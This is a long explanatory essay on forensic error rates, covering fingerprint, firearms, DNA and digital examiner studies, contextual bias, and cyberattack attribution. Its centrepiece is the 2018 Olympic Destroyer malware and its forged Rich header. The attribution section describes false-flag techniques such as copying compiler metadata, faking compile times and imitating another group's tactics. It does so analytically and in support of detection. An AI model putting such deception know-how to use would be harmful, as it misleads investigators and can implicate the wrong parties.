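*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes a black-box test of 169 working examiners. The researchers did not look at how the examiners reached their answers.

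The researchers assembled 356 latent prints, the partial and often smudged marks that fingers leave by accident, and 484 exemplars, which are prints taken deliberately from a known person. They combined these into 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. They made the different-finger pairs difficult by choosing lookalikes from searches of the FBI's database, which is also how Mayfield's print had come up. At the time of the study, the database held prints from about 580 million fingers.

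Each examiner received about 100 pairs on a computer, in a fixed order, and could not return to earlier ones. The examiner first decided whether the latent print had enough detail for a comparison. If it did, the examiner reported an identification (same finger), an exclusion (different fingers) or an inconclusive result. The researchers then checked each answer against the true origin of the prints.

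In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners made six false identifications, a false positive rate of about 0.15%, which the paper rounds to 0.1%. Five examiners made these errors, and no two made the same one. False exclusions were far more common, at 7.5% of same-finger pairs, and 85% of examiners made at least one. Yet 65% of participants said they knew of no such error in their own work since training. Years of experience had no significant relationship with accuracy.

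Examiners' hedged answers were also informative. Of the pairs they marked as inconclusive but with corresponding features, 80.6% came from the same finger, compared with 99.8% of the pairs they marked as identifications. Making examiners choose between "match" and "no match" would have hidden that difference.

Examiners often disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. They were unanimous on only 48% of the same-finger pairs. About seven months later, 72 of the examiners judged 25 of their earlier pairs again. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive.

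By 2022 the FBI's database covered 1.28 billion fingers. *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (Noblis, 2022), the instructions for a successor study, raised the concern that a larger database would return closer lookalikes and so make comparisons harder. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reported the study's results for 156 examiners. Each examiner received 80 different-finger pairs and 20 same-finger pairs. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) notes that nobody told the examiners this proportion.

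| True origin | Identification | Exclusion | Inconclusive | Latent print not usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | 62.6% | 4.2% | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Different fingers | 0.2% | 69.8% | 12.9% | 17.2% |

The false positive rate had not clearly risen. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the rate would have been less than half as high if that person had not volunteered.

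These studies tested how examiners compare two prints, but a database search can fail before that comparison. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics center at Iowa State University, describes a quality-control test in which examiners made no false identifications but found no match for 41% of the prints, although the database contained a print from the same finger. When the software returned the right candidate, examiners wrongly excluded it only twice. A search that finds no match is therefore weak evidence that the person who left the print is not in the database.

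### Firearms examiners

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Several studies have tested their accuracy since PCAST's 2016 report.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes an FBI study with 173 volunteers. To make the task hard, the researchers used steel cartridge cases, which take marks poorly, and guns that had mostly come off the production line one after another. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues gave 228 examiners cartridge cases from guns that had been in ordinary circulation.

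| Study | False identifications, different guns | Inconclusive, different guns | Inconclusive, same gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 0.7% | 65% | 20% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.9% | 51% | 24% |
| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.6% | 36% | 6.5% |

As with fingerprints, a few people made most of the errors. About 80% of the FBI study's volunteers made no error on bullets, while one wrongly identified 4 of 18. Rates also vary with the gun, the ammunition and the damage to the bullet. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) discusses a test of 49 examiners in which bullets from older Glock 17 pistols produced far more inconclusive or unsuitable results than those from other guns. The group, made up mostly of firearms examiners, warns that quoting one overall rate from that test is likely to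 mislead.

Examiners did much worse on a 2023 commercial proficiency test described in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026). About 280 examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of them. One bullet was easy to exclude because it came from a different type of gun. On the other three, 19.2% of answers were false identifications. Those three came from a single other gun, so one misjudgment could produce three errors, but 22% of the examiners made at least one false identification.

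The examiners' professional association investigated and found that nobody had mixed up the samples. Some examiners had let expectations or outside information influence them. Others misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed. Some had treated a lack of disagreement between the marks as agreement. This last mistake is evidential overreach, since two worn bullets may show no differences only because they have few marks to compare.

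### How to count an inconclusive answer

Suppose an examiner compares 100 pairs of bullets, each pair from two different guns, and reports 1 identification, 39 exclusions and 60 inconclusives. The error rate is 1% of all pairs, or 2.5% of the 40 definite answers. If inconclusives count as errors, it is 61%. For the bullets in the FBI study, the same three rates are 0.7%, 2.0% and 66%.

Most researchers who run these studies, including Monson and colleagues, calculate error rates over all pairs, including those judged inconclusive. They argue that an examiner who reports an inconclusive result makes no claim about the source and so cannot make a false one. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) defends the inconclusive option using decision theory. If a false identification does much more harm than giving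 no answer, an examiner with weak evidence may do best to give none.

PCAST preferred to count only definite answers when calculating error rates. The psychologist Jeff Kukucka does too, and he criticized a study of handwriting examiners that had reported 114 false positives in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. His paper *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022) argues that including inconclusives in the denominator in effect treats them as correct. Leaving them out raises the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answer in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) that their study did not count inconclusives as correct, because an inconclusive result does not raise the rate of correct exclusions. They had also published the rate without inconclusives.

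Supporters of the 61% figure use it to show how much the low figures leave out, and hardly anyone offers it as an estimate of how often examiners are wrong. The statistician Maria Cuellar told Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) that a student who answered "inconclusive" on her exam would not get credit, but she also said she does not know whether the true error rate is anywhere near 50%. *How to make better forensic decisions* argues that the inconclusive option lets examiners skip the comparisons in which they are most likely to err, so a study shows little about how well they can judge those comparisons.

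Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist, proposed in 2020 that an inconclusive finding should count as an error only when the evidence was good enough for a definite answer. They suggested using a panel of experts or the majority view of the examiners tested to judge whether it was. But the majority can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study with 45 instances in which an examiner reported an identification and the consensus was exclusion, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

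Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, recommend publishing the percentages of identifications, exclusions and inconclusives, separately for same-source and different-source pairs, instead of a single error rate. The fingerprint table above uses this format. They point out that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" every time has an error rate of zero but is useless. They treat whether an examiner should have reached a conclusion as a separate question, which depends on whether the examiner followed the method's written criteria.

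The full table also shows that an inconclusive result can be evidence. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners called comparisons inconclusive about five and a half times as often when the cartridge cases came from different guns as when they came from the same gun. An inconclusive result therefore tends to favor a defendant who says his gun did not fire the shot, and the researchers urge prosecutors to disclose such results to the defense.

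Swofford and colleagues make the stronger argument. A juror who hears "identification" needs to know how often examiners reach that conclusion when the source is the same and how often they reach it when the source is different. Both figures should be shares of all pairs, including those judged inconclusive. The 1% in the example is therefore the right figure for judging a reported match, provided that examiners answer "inconclusive" as readily in casework as in the test. A laboratory deciding whether the method is worth its cost should care more about the 60 inconclusive comparisons.

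### How an error rate limits the strength of a match

The likelihood ratio of a reported match depends on how often examiners also report one when the sources differ. Two samples from different sources can produce a reported match in two ways. They may really share the pattern by coincidence, with probability r, or the examiner may report a match by mistake when they do not, with probability e. Even if the examiner never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio is at most

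LR = 1 / [ r + (1 − r) × e ]

Suppose that only one person in ten trillion shares the pattern and that the examiner wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons. When the samples come from different people, the probability of a reported match is then about 1/1,000, almost all of it due to examiner error. This probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1,000, even if the pattern were a thousand times rarer. An examiner who tells a jury only how rare the pattern is leaves out the error rate, which is the larger source of doubt.

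Actual likelihood ratios are lower because examiners also miss true matches. In the 2011 fingerprint study, among pairs they judged usable, examiners identified about 61% of same-finger pairs and falsely identified 0.15% of different-finger pairs, which gives a ratio of about 400. The ratio from the FBI's bullet data is about 110. Guyll and colleagues estimated a ratio of 177 for cartridge cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 71 to above 1,000.

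A likelihood ratio of 1,000 is strong evidence against someone the police already have good reason to suspect. If the odds were even before the comparison, the probability that the suspect is the source rises to 99.9%. If the suspect's name came out of a database and the odds were 1 to 10,000, it rises only to about 9%. In Mayfield's case, investigators had nothing besides the fingerprint comparison that placed him in Spain.

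The limit is an average for the whole procedure over many prints, and it may be much higher for a clear, complete print than for a smudged one. A second examiner who does not know the first result could raise it considerably, since no two examiners in the 2011 study made the same false identification. The second check adds much less if the examiner knows the first result, as the FBI's did in the Mayfield case. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent. If it wrongly reports a match in 1 of every 50 comparisons with unrelated malware, its reported matches have a likelihood ratio of at most 50, however distinctive the shared code is.

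### When a study finds no errors

Some studies report no errors. Monson and colleagues list one from 2018 in which 10 examiners made 344 comparisons of cartridge cases without a mistake. Taking a false positive rate of zero literally would remove the limit on the likelihood ratio, even though a small study can easily miss a rare error.

When a study finds no errors, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true error rate could be. If that rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A higher error rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

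For 344 comparisons, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 0.9%, which supports a likelihood ratio of at most about 115. The actual upper limit is higher, because only different-source comparisons can produce false positives and some of the 344 were between cartridge cases from the same gun. To show at the same confidence level that the false positive rate is below 1 in 1,000, a study would need about 3,000 different-source comparisons without an error.

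The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. In black-box studies they are not, because the same examiner answers many questions and many examiners see the same pair. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) therefore rejects simple calculations that treat each answer as a separate trial. The effect can be large. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report no unsatisfactory results in 570 determinations at the crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, which would put the upper limit at 0.5%. But those determinations came from 51 mock cases, and if each case amounts to one independent trial, the limit is about 6%.

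### Volunteers who know they are being tested

Nearly all of these examiners volunteered. In the FBI firearms study, 256 people expressed interest, but only 173 took part after learning how much work it involved. Confident or conscientious examiners may be more likely to sign up and finish. In the 2022 fingerprint study, about 9% of the assigned comparisons also went unanswered, and if people skipped the hardest pairs, the study's error rates are too low. In *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, Khan and Carriquiry (2022) criticize researchers who assume that an otherwise well-designed study lets them state an error rate for a whole discipline. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 validation studies and concluded that serious flaws made them invalid, which leaves the error rate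 unknown.

Examiners also know they are in a study and may answer more cautiously. Scurich and colleagues found in a 2022 survey that firearms examiners called about 20% of their real cases inconclusive, while the rate in studies was above 50%. If the examiner in the example above reported only 20 inconclusives in casework, 40 more pairs would receive definite answers. If the examiner were wrong on those as often as on the original 40, they would make two false identifications per 100 pairs instead of one. The number would probably be higher, because the examiner found the additional pairs too hard to call in the test.

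But caution may not explain the whole gap. Examiners call comparisons inconclusive far more often when the bullets came from different guns, as they did in two-thirds of the FBI study's comparisons. If police usually send in the right gun, casework will produce fewer inconclusives even if examiners behave as they did in the study. If four of every five comparisons had involved the right gun, the FBI's volunteers would have called about 30% of the bullet comparisons inconclusive, instead of 51%.

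More direct evidence comes from the Houston laboratory, where managers have mixed mock cases into the ordinary workload since 2015. Examiners know about the mock cases. They earn a gift card for spotting one, but owe the director a dollar if they mistake a real case for a test. One examiner recognized a test because the gun smelled too old. Scurich, working with the laboratory's staff, reported in 2025 that examiners who had spotted the test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive".

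The data are too thin to support Dror's claim that this result refutes black-box studies as researchers have conducted them so far. According to Undark, only 3 of 11 examiners recognized tests, and the laboratory had designed the program for quality control. Nobody randomly assigned which examiners would know they were being tested, so the tests they recognized may have differed in other ways from those they did not. The journal that published the paper has opened an investigation after complaints about it. Peter Stout, the laboratory's director and a co-author, thinks examiners do behave differently when they know they are being tested, but says the results may not generalize to the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the country. Even with the mock cases hidden in casework, Houston's examiners reported inconclusive findings in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite true answer.

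### Experiments on bias

In black-box studies, examiners see two prints but no details of the case, such as a confession or the suspect's religion. Other experiments include such details to measure contextual bias, a shift in judgment caused by facts irrelevant to the artifact.

Dror, Charlton and Peron used the Mayfield case in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006). A colleague showed each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid bombings, and asked the examiner to ignore that story and judge only the prints. Each pair actually came from a case in which the same examiner had reported a match about five years earlier. This time, three examiners said the prints did not match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one reported a match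 again.

The experiment had no control group of examiners who saw their old prints without the story. The 2012 retest is a rough substitute, in which examiners changed about 11% of their identifications without being told a misleading story. At that rate, at least four of five examiners would change their answers in only about one in 1,500 such experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the prints were unusually ambiguous. Five people are still too few to estimate how often context changes a conclusion. The story was also extreme and pushed examiners away from a match, so the experiment shows that they are suggestible but not that they usually lean toward guilt.

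The same problem can also arise with DNA evidence when a sample contains DNA from several people. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian used a mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the men charged had accepted a plea deal and testified against another suspect. The state's analysts knew this, and reported that they could not exclude that suspect as a contributor to the mixture. The researchers gave the same DNA data to 17 analysts at another laboratory without telling them about the case. Only one agreed with the original finding, while twelve excluded the suspect and four called the result inconclusive.

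This comparison is suggestive but cannot isolate the effect of the story. The original analysts worked in a different laboratory and may have followed different rules, and none of the new analysts received the story. The 17 analysts also disagreed among themselves despite having the same information, so context does not explain all of the variation.

An examiner who knows about a confession may require less similarity before reporting a match. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that this lower threshold puts innocent suspects at greater risk, particularly because examiners usually hear about the case from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. The jury may also count the confession twice, once directly and again through a match that the confession helped to produce. The paper acknowledges that little is known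 about how examiners set their thresholds in real cases.

Digital examiners have had much less testing. *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners* (Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues, 2022) describes NIST's exercise with a simulated phone and hard drive. Forensic Resources, a website for defense lawyers, reports that 77 of the 394 people who registered for one part finished it, and 102 of 450 finished the other. Completing a certification program was the only background factor associated with a better score.

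*A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics* (Sunde and Dror, 2021) reports the first experiment on contextual bias in digital forensics. Sunde and Dror gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same evidence file, a copy of a work computer, and asked them to investigate a leak of confidential information. One group learned that the suspect had confessed. Another learned that he had sided with the workers in a wage dispute, which hinted at a motive. A third received information suggesting he was innocent, and a control group received only the basic scenario. The researchers counted how many of 11 chosen traces, such as emails and chat messages, each examiner reported.

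None of the examiners found all 11 traces, and about two-thirds found between five and eight. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, the group that had reason to think the suspect innocent found the fewest traces, and the group with the hint of a motive found the most. The group given a confession found about as many as the control group, so stronger suggestions of guilt did not always lead examiners to find more. Examiners who already had a confession may have seen less need to search.

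Examiners who had received the same story also disagreed about what was in the file. The most consistent group scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.80 or more indicates strong agreement and anything below 0.667 is inadequate. These results concern which traces examiners noticed. An examiner who overlooks an email that would clear the suspect may write a report whose conclusion follows reasonably from the evidence it cites but still accuses the wrong person.

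## Attributing cyberattacks from code and behavior

Analysts who name the group behind a cyberattack seldom find out whether they were right, because the culprits are usually abroad and rarely stand trial. Researchers can test fingerprint examiners, by contrast, using prints whose source is known. A wrong name for an attacker can go uncorrected for years and do a lot of harm in the meantime. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) pointed out that if the United States had wrongly blamed North Korea for that year's attack on the Winter Olympics, the result could have been sanctions or war.

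An analyst who attributes a malicious file to a government makes at least three inferences: that the same people made this file and some earlier ones, that those people belong to a particular group, and that the group works for that government. Most of the artifacts inside malware are relevant only to the first inference.

### What malware reveals about its makers

When a developer compiles a program, the compiler normally writes the date and time into the file. Many of these compile times together may show the developer's working hours. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a campaign that the security company CrowdStrike attributed to attackers in Russia because most of the compile times fell within Russian working hours. Network activity can show a schedule too. According to a US indictment of five Chinese army officers, they ran their control servers during Shanghai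 business hours and turned them off at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends. But a schedule is evidence of a time zone at most, and Shanghai shares its time zone with Singapore, Manila and Perth. A developer can also fake a compile time by changing the computer's clock or editing a few bytes of the finished file.

Language settings and word choices can also narrow the list of suspects. In 2014 Kaspersky exposed an espionage program called Careto, whose configuration data came from machines set to Spanish. The program contained slang that Kaspersky's analysts thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. One file also contained a build path, the folder where the developer kept the project, that included "CaretoPruebas3.0" ("pruebas" is Spanish for "tests"). These clues suggest a Spanish-speaking developer, but Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries. The clues are also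 ordinary text and settings, which Rid and Buchanan consider fairly easy to fake in a sophisticated operation.

Programs built with Microsoft's standard tools usually contain compiler metadata called the Rich header, which Microsoft has never documented. Each entry lists a tool, its version and the number of components it produced. If two files have the same unusual header, their developers probably used the same setup and similar source files. But anyone who knows where the header is can copy it from one file to another.

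Shared code can be strong or weak evidence, depending on who had access to it. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program, shared important modules that were not in general circulation. The security company Symantec concluded that Duqu's makers had Stuxnet's source code, not just a captured copy of the finished program, which made common authorship quite likely. Sharing Mimikatz, a free password-stealing tool, is weak evidence because many groups build it into their own malware. Some groups get their software from a common supplier, which the security company FireEye calls a digital quartermaster. Shared code may then identify the supplier without showing which customer carried out the attack.

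Attackers need servers to issue commands and receive stolen data, and they often reuse them, which lets analysts connect one intrusion to another. They may own a server, rent one or hijack one without the owner noticing. Renting leaves business records, but even genuine records can fail to show where the attacker is. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist, describes an attempt to trace a control server in Argentina. A Bulgarian reseller had sold it to a customer connecting from Norway, but the Norwegian address belonged to a service that hides its users' locations. A related web domain had a Swedish address and phone number. The email address used to register it also appeared as a contact for a small network in Kazakhstan, where the trail ended without establishing the attackers' location.

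Analysts also compare attackers' habits, which they call tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), such as how a group first gets into a network, how it steals passwords and what it does next. Habits are harder to change than a server address because a group has to retrain its people. But MITRE, an American nonprofit, publishes a catalogue of well-known groups' techniques called ATT&CK, which an attacker can use to imitate another group.

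Some evidence is hard to fake. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant and probably a set of the same centrifuges for testing, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. Attackers' personal slips can also help identify them. A CrowdStrike researcher, Nathaniel Hartley, used registration data to connect the online handle "cpyy" to a man in Shanghai, then used the man's online photographs to identify a building that housed a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan found this case convincing because it combined several sources. They also report that security companies disagree about this kind of research, and that FireEye and Kaspersky are more skeptical than others.

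### From a cluster to a named group

Most analysts group intrusions that share servers, tools and targets into a cluster with a neutral label before they ask which country was responsible. The security company Mandiant uses "UNC", for uncategorized, and a number. With this label, the company claims only that the events belong together. In December 2020 it gave the label UNC2452 to the intruders who had tampered with updates of the SolarWinds network software. It merged that cluster into APT29, a group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service, only in April 2022, a year after the US government had blamed that service.

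"APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a group that runs long campaigns. Companies draw the boundaries between groups differently, so one company may report a single group where another reports two. When analysts add a cluster of activity to a named group, the cluster's tools and servers become part of that group's profile, so a mistaken merger makes later mistakes more likely.

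Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts study how the attackers got in and what their code did. At the operational level, they combine these technical findings with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. The strategic level concerns who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. Log files can show how an intruder entered, but code seldom reveals a motive, and more technical detail does not necessarily help. Governments have an advantage at the upper levels because they can also use intercepted calls, informants and satellite images.

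In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while Washington was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, led instead to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Officials were right about the route the traffic took, but they had linked it to Iraq because of the timing. Investigators found the teenagers before anyone acted on the suspicion.

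Later that year, investigators discovered another set of intrusions, which they called Moonlight Maze, into American military and research networks. This time military intelligence staff supplemented the computer records with intercepted communications and human sources. They also studied old aerial images of suspect buildings for signs of new communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this additional evidence allowed investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

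Political expectations can mislead analysts even when the technical work is good. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few Shia activists in their own country had carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might be tempted to conclude that Iran had given the orders, even if they had found nothing connecting the activists to Iran. Dror and his colleagues studied the same kind of contextual bias in fingerprint examiners, though here the misleading context is a country's foreign policy.

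### What "moderate confidence" means

Analysts normally grade their conclusions, and US intelligence agencies use separate scales for the probability of a statement and the strength of its basis. Under their published standards, "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95%, while "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence describe the quality of the sources and reasoning. An analyst relying on one untested informant might judge that group A was very likely responsible but have low confidence in that judgment, because a single new fact could overturn it.

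Security companies use similar phrases, often without defining them. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, had "moderate confidence" that a particular piece of malware was the one used against the 2018 Olympics, a judgment that did not cover who the attacker was. Securelist described a stray line of text in a phishing document as a "low confidence indicator" that its sender had also launched the Olympic malware. Neither gave a percentage, so readers cannot easily check how well calibrated such statements are, even if the truth later comes out.

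### Olympic Destroyer

On the evening of February 9, 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware spread through the networks of the organizers and their suppliers. Display monitors and Wi-Fi failed. The Olympics website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets, and at one resort the ski lifts and gates stopped working. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords and used them to copy itself to more computers. It then ran a wiper, a component that destroyed files.

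Competing theories appeared within days. On February 12, Talos noted similarities to NotPetya, destructive malware that had spread from Ukraine in 2017 and that Western governments would soon blame on Russia. The same day, the Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese groups. According to Talos, Intezer had found that 18.5% of the code also appeared in a password-stealing tool used by a group called APT3. This was weak evidence of a link to APT3, because the group's tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Intezer had stronger evidence in a function for generating encryption keys, which it had previously seen only in malware from another Chinese group, APT10.

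Microsoft announced that the malware used EternalRomance, an attack technique that NotPetya had also used, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Talos found a possible source of the confusion in the malware's code, which contained four unused data structures that also appear in a public demonstration of a related technique. They could have been planted to mislead analysts or left over from an abandoned feature.

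Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* reported small overlaps with many unrelated groups. The company concluded that the overlaps did not help identify the developer and that someone might have planted them to confuse researchers. Some news outlets suggested that Fancy Bear, a Russian group, was responsible, because CrowdStrike had seen it stealing passwords from sports organizations the previous autumn. But CrowdStrike's head of intelligence said there was no evidence connecting Fancy Bear to the Olympic attack.

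North Korea seemed the best match on technical grounds. Bluenoroff, a branch of the country's best-known hacking operation, the Lazarus Group, had targeted banks and stolen from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The malware from that theft included a file called evtchk.bat, and Olympic Destroyer looked for one called evtchk.txt. Bluenoroff's wiper and Olympic Destroyer's also both overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes. Talos regarded the file name as a weak clue and the wiping method as a stronger one, because it knew of no other malware that treated large files the same way. Securelist called the wiping code "no more than a weak link", partly because Bluenoroff's version also renamed each file before deleting it. Talos added that published reports had described both features, so anyone could have copied them.

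The Rich header looked like much better evidence. On February 13, four days after the attack, Kaspersky's software found that the wiper's header was identical to one in a Bluenoroff file and matched nothing else in the company's collection of clean and malicious programs. If Kaspersky had published the match that day, it would have seemed to link the wiper uniquely to Bluenoroff.

Its researchers held back from attributing the attack to Lazarus because other facts did not fit. Lazarus protected its hidden components with passwords of 30 or more characters and never stored them inside the malware, whereas Olympic Destroyer used the password "123" and stored it in its own code, which made the protection useless. North Korea also had little obvious reason to sabotage an opening ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

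The researchers therefore checked whether the header matched its file. According to the header, the developer had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the late 1990s, to build the program from three C++ source files and some other components. This was accurate for the Bluenoroff file. But the Olympic wiper referred to a Windows component, mscoree.dll, that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers then built an almost identical program with Visual Studio 2010. Its header was completely different, with 14 C++ components instead of three and entries for the 2010 tools that the wiper's header lacked. No standard build could have produced both the wiper's code and its header. Securelist concluded that somebody had copied the header from a Bluenoroff file.

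A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its header appeared genuine, and it lacked the other version's 60-minute delay before shutting a computer down. Its compile time was 10:42 a.m. GMT that day, after the attack had begun. Kaspersky thought the attackers had made this version in a hurry and forgotten to add the false header. The company acknowledged that the compile time could be fake, but the mismatch in the first copy proves the forgery without it.

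Vitaly Kamluk, who led Kaspersky's research in the Asia-Pacific region, told *ITPro* that it was as if a criminal had left another person's DNA at the scene. The comparison is good in one respect, because a laboratory could have matched the DNA perfectly and still pointed police to the wrong person. Comparing the header with the rest of the same file exposed the forgery, and a more precise match with Bluenoroff would not have helped.

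### Who was responsible

The forged header showed that the attackers wanted investigators to blame Lazarus, but it did not identify the attackers. Kaspersky noted that the attackers had used the same kinds of anonymous hosting as Fancy Bear, which it calls Sofacy, but added that somebody might be framing that group too. Talos declined to name anyone and wrote that, without more from intelligence agencies, the evidence was contradictory.

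In late February the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed American officials, that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. Talos told CyberScoop that it did not know how or why the artifacts had ended up in the malware. Securelist dismissed the newspaper's report as rumor because readers could not verify any of it. The officials may have had excellent evidence, but outsiders could not tell whether their claim was better supported than the other confident claims made that month.

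In October 2020 a federal grand jury indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455, a group that researchers call Sandworm. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that they had studied Lazarus malware in the months before the Olympic Destroyer attack in order to imitate it. The indictment names the officers accused of helping to develop Olympic Destroyer and alleges that, shortly after releasing it, the attackers logged into a server in Moscow to look for news of the damage. Much of this concerns what particular people did on particular days, which nobody could have learned from the malware alone. John Demers, the official who announced the charges, said the attempt to blame North Korea had failed. The department's announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, states that the charges are only accusations and that the men are presumed innocent.

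The case for Russian responsibility is strong, but the indictment is less convincing about the motive. It describes the campaign as a response to the International Olympic Committee's decision on December 5, 2017, to suspend Russia's Olympic committee over doping. But it also says the attackers began preparing their phishing emails in early November and the malware attack on December 4, so those preparations could not have been a response to the decision. Anger over the years-long doping dispute remains a plausible motive, and the attackers may have expected the suspension, but that is a different claim from the indictment's.

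### Weighing rival explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a method for cases like this called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The aim is to reject the explanations with the most evidence against them, since almost any favored theory can collect some support. Applied to what Kaspersky and Talos knew in March 2018, it might look like this:

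| Evidence | Lazarus, without disguise | Another group posing as Lazarus | Lazarus, forging its own traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name and wiping method resemble Lazarus's | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Rich header is identical to one from Lazarus | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Header does not match the code in the file | Contradicts | Fits | Fits |
| Password is "123" instead of 30 or more characters | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
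| Kim Jong-un's sister attended the ceremony | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |

The top two rows contain the most striking evidence, but it fits all three explanations and so cannot help to choose among them. An analyst who never considered imitation would leave out the middle column and count both rows as evidence for Lazarus. The third row rules out an undisguised Lazarus attack.

The last explanation is a double bluff, in which Lazarus planted a bad forgery of its own work so that investigators would clear it. Securelist thought this unlikely, since the plan would have worked only if researchers found the header and then proved it false. The table does not rule out a double bluff. It also does not implicate Russia, because Sandworm belongs in the middle column with every other capable attacker, so naming Sandworm required a different kind of evidence.

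The method still relies on the analyst's judgment to fill in the cells, and counting the cells would give a politician's travel plans the same weight as a technical impossibility. The clues also may not be independent, since a forger could have copied both the file name and the wiping method from published reports on Lazarus.

### How imitation weakens a clue

Imitation also lowers the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, a code fragment found in 80% of group A's malware and 10% of everyone else's raised the probability that A was responsible from 5% to about 30%. Suppose other groups copy the fragment until it appears in 30% of their malware. The ratio falls from 8 to about 2.7. Of 1,000 samples, 40 from group A and 285 from other groups would then contain the fragment, so the probability that group A is responsible falls to about 12%.

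Group A's own behavior has not changed. An analyst relying on last year's 10% figure would still report a 30% probability, more than twice the correct one, and could not detect the mistake from the sample.

A clue that analysts have never seen outside one group is especially attractive to a forger. Kaspersky's collection contained no other match for the Lazarus header, but the header's near-zero frequency among other groups describes developers who were not trying to deceive anyone. A likelihood ratio based on that frequency alone would be enormous. If there is a 5% chance that some other attacker would plant the header in an operation like this one, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.05, or 20, however rare the header is in ordinary malware. With the same 5% starting probability for Lazarus, a perfect match would make Lazarus only about 51% likely to be responsible. An examiner's error rate limits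 the strength of a fingerprint match in the same way.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often attackers plant false evidence, because analysts never discover the successful cases. The rate probably varies with the target, since a state sabotaging the Olympics has much more to gain from elaborate forgery than an extortion gang does.

### AI agents that imitate known groups

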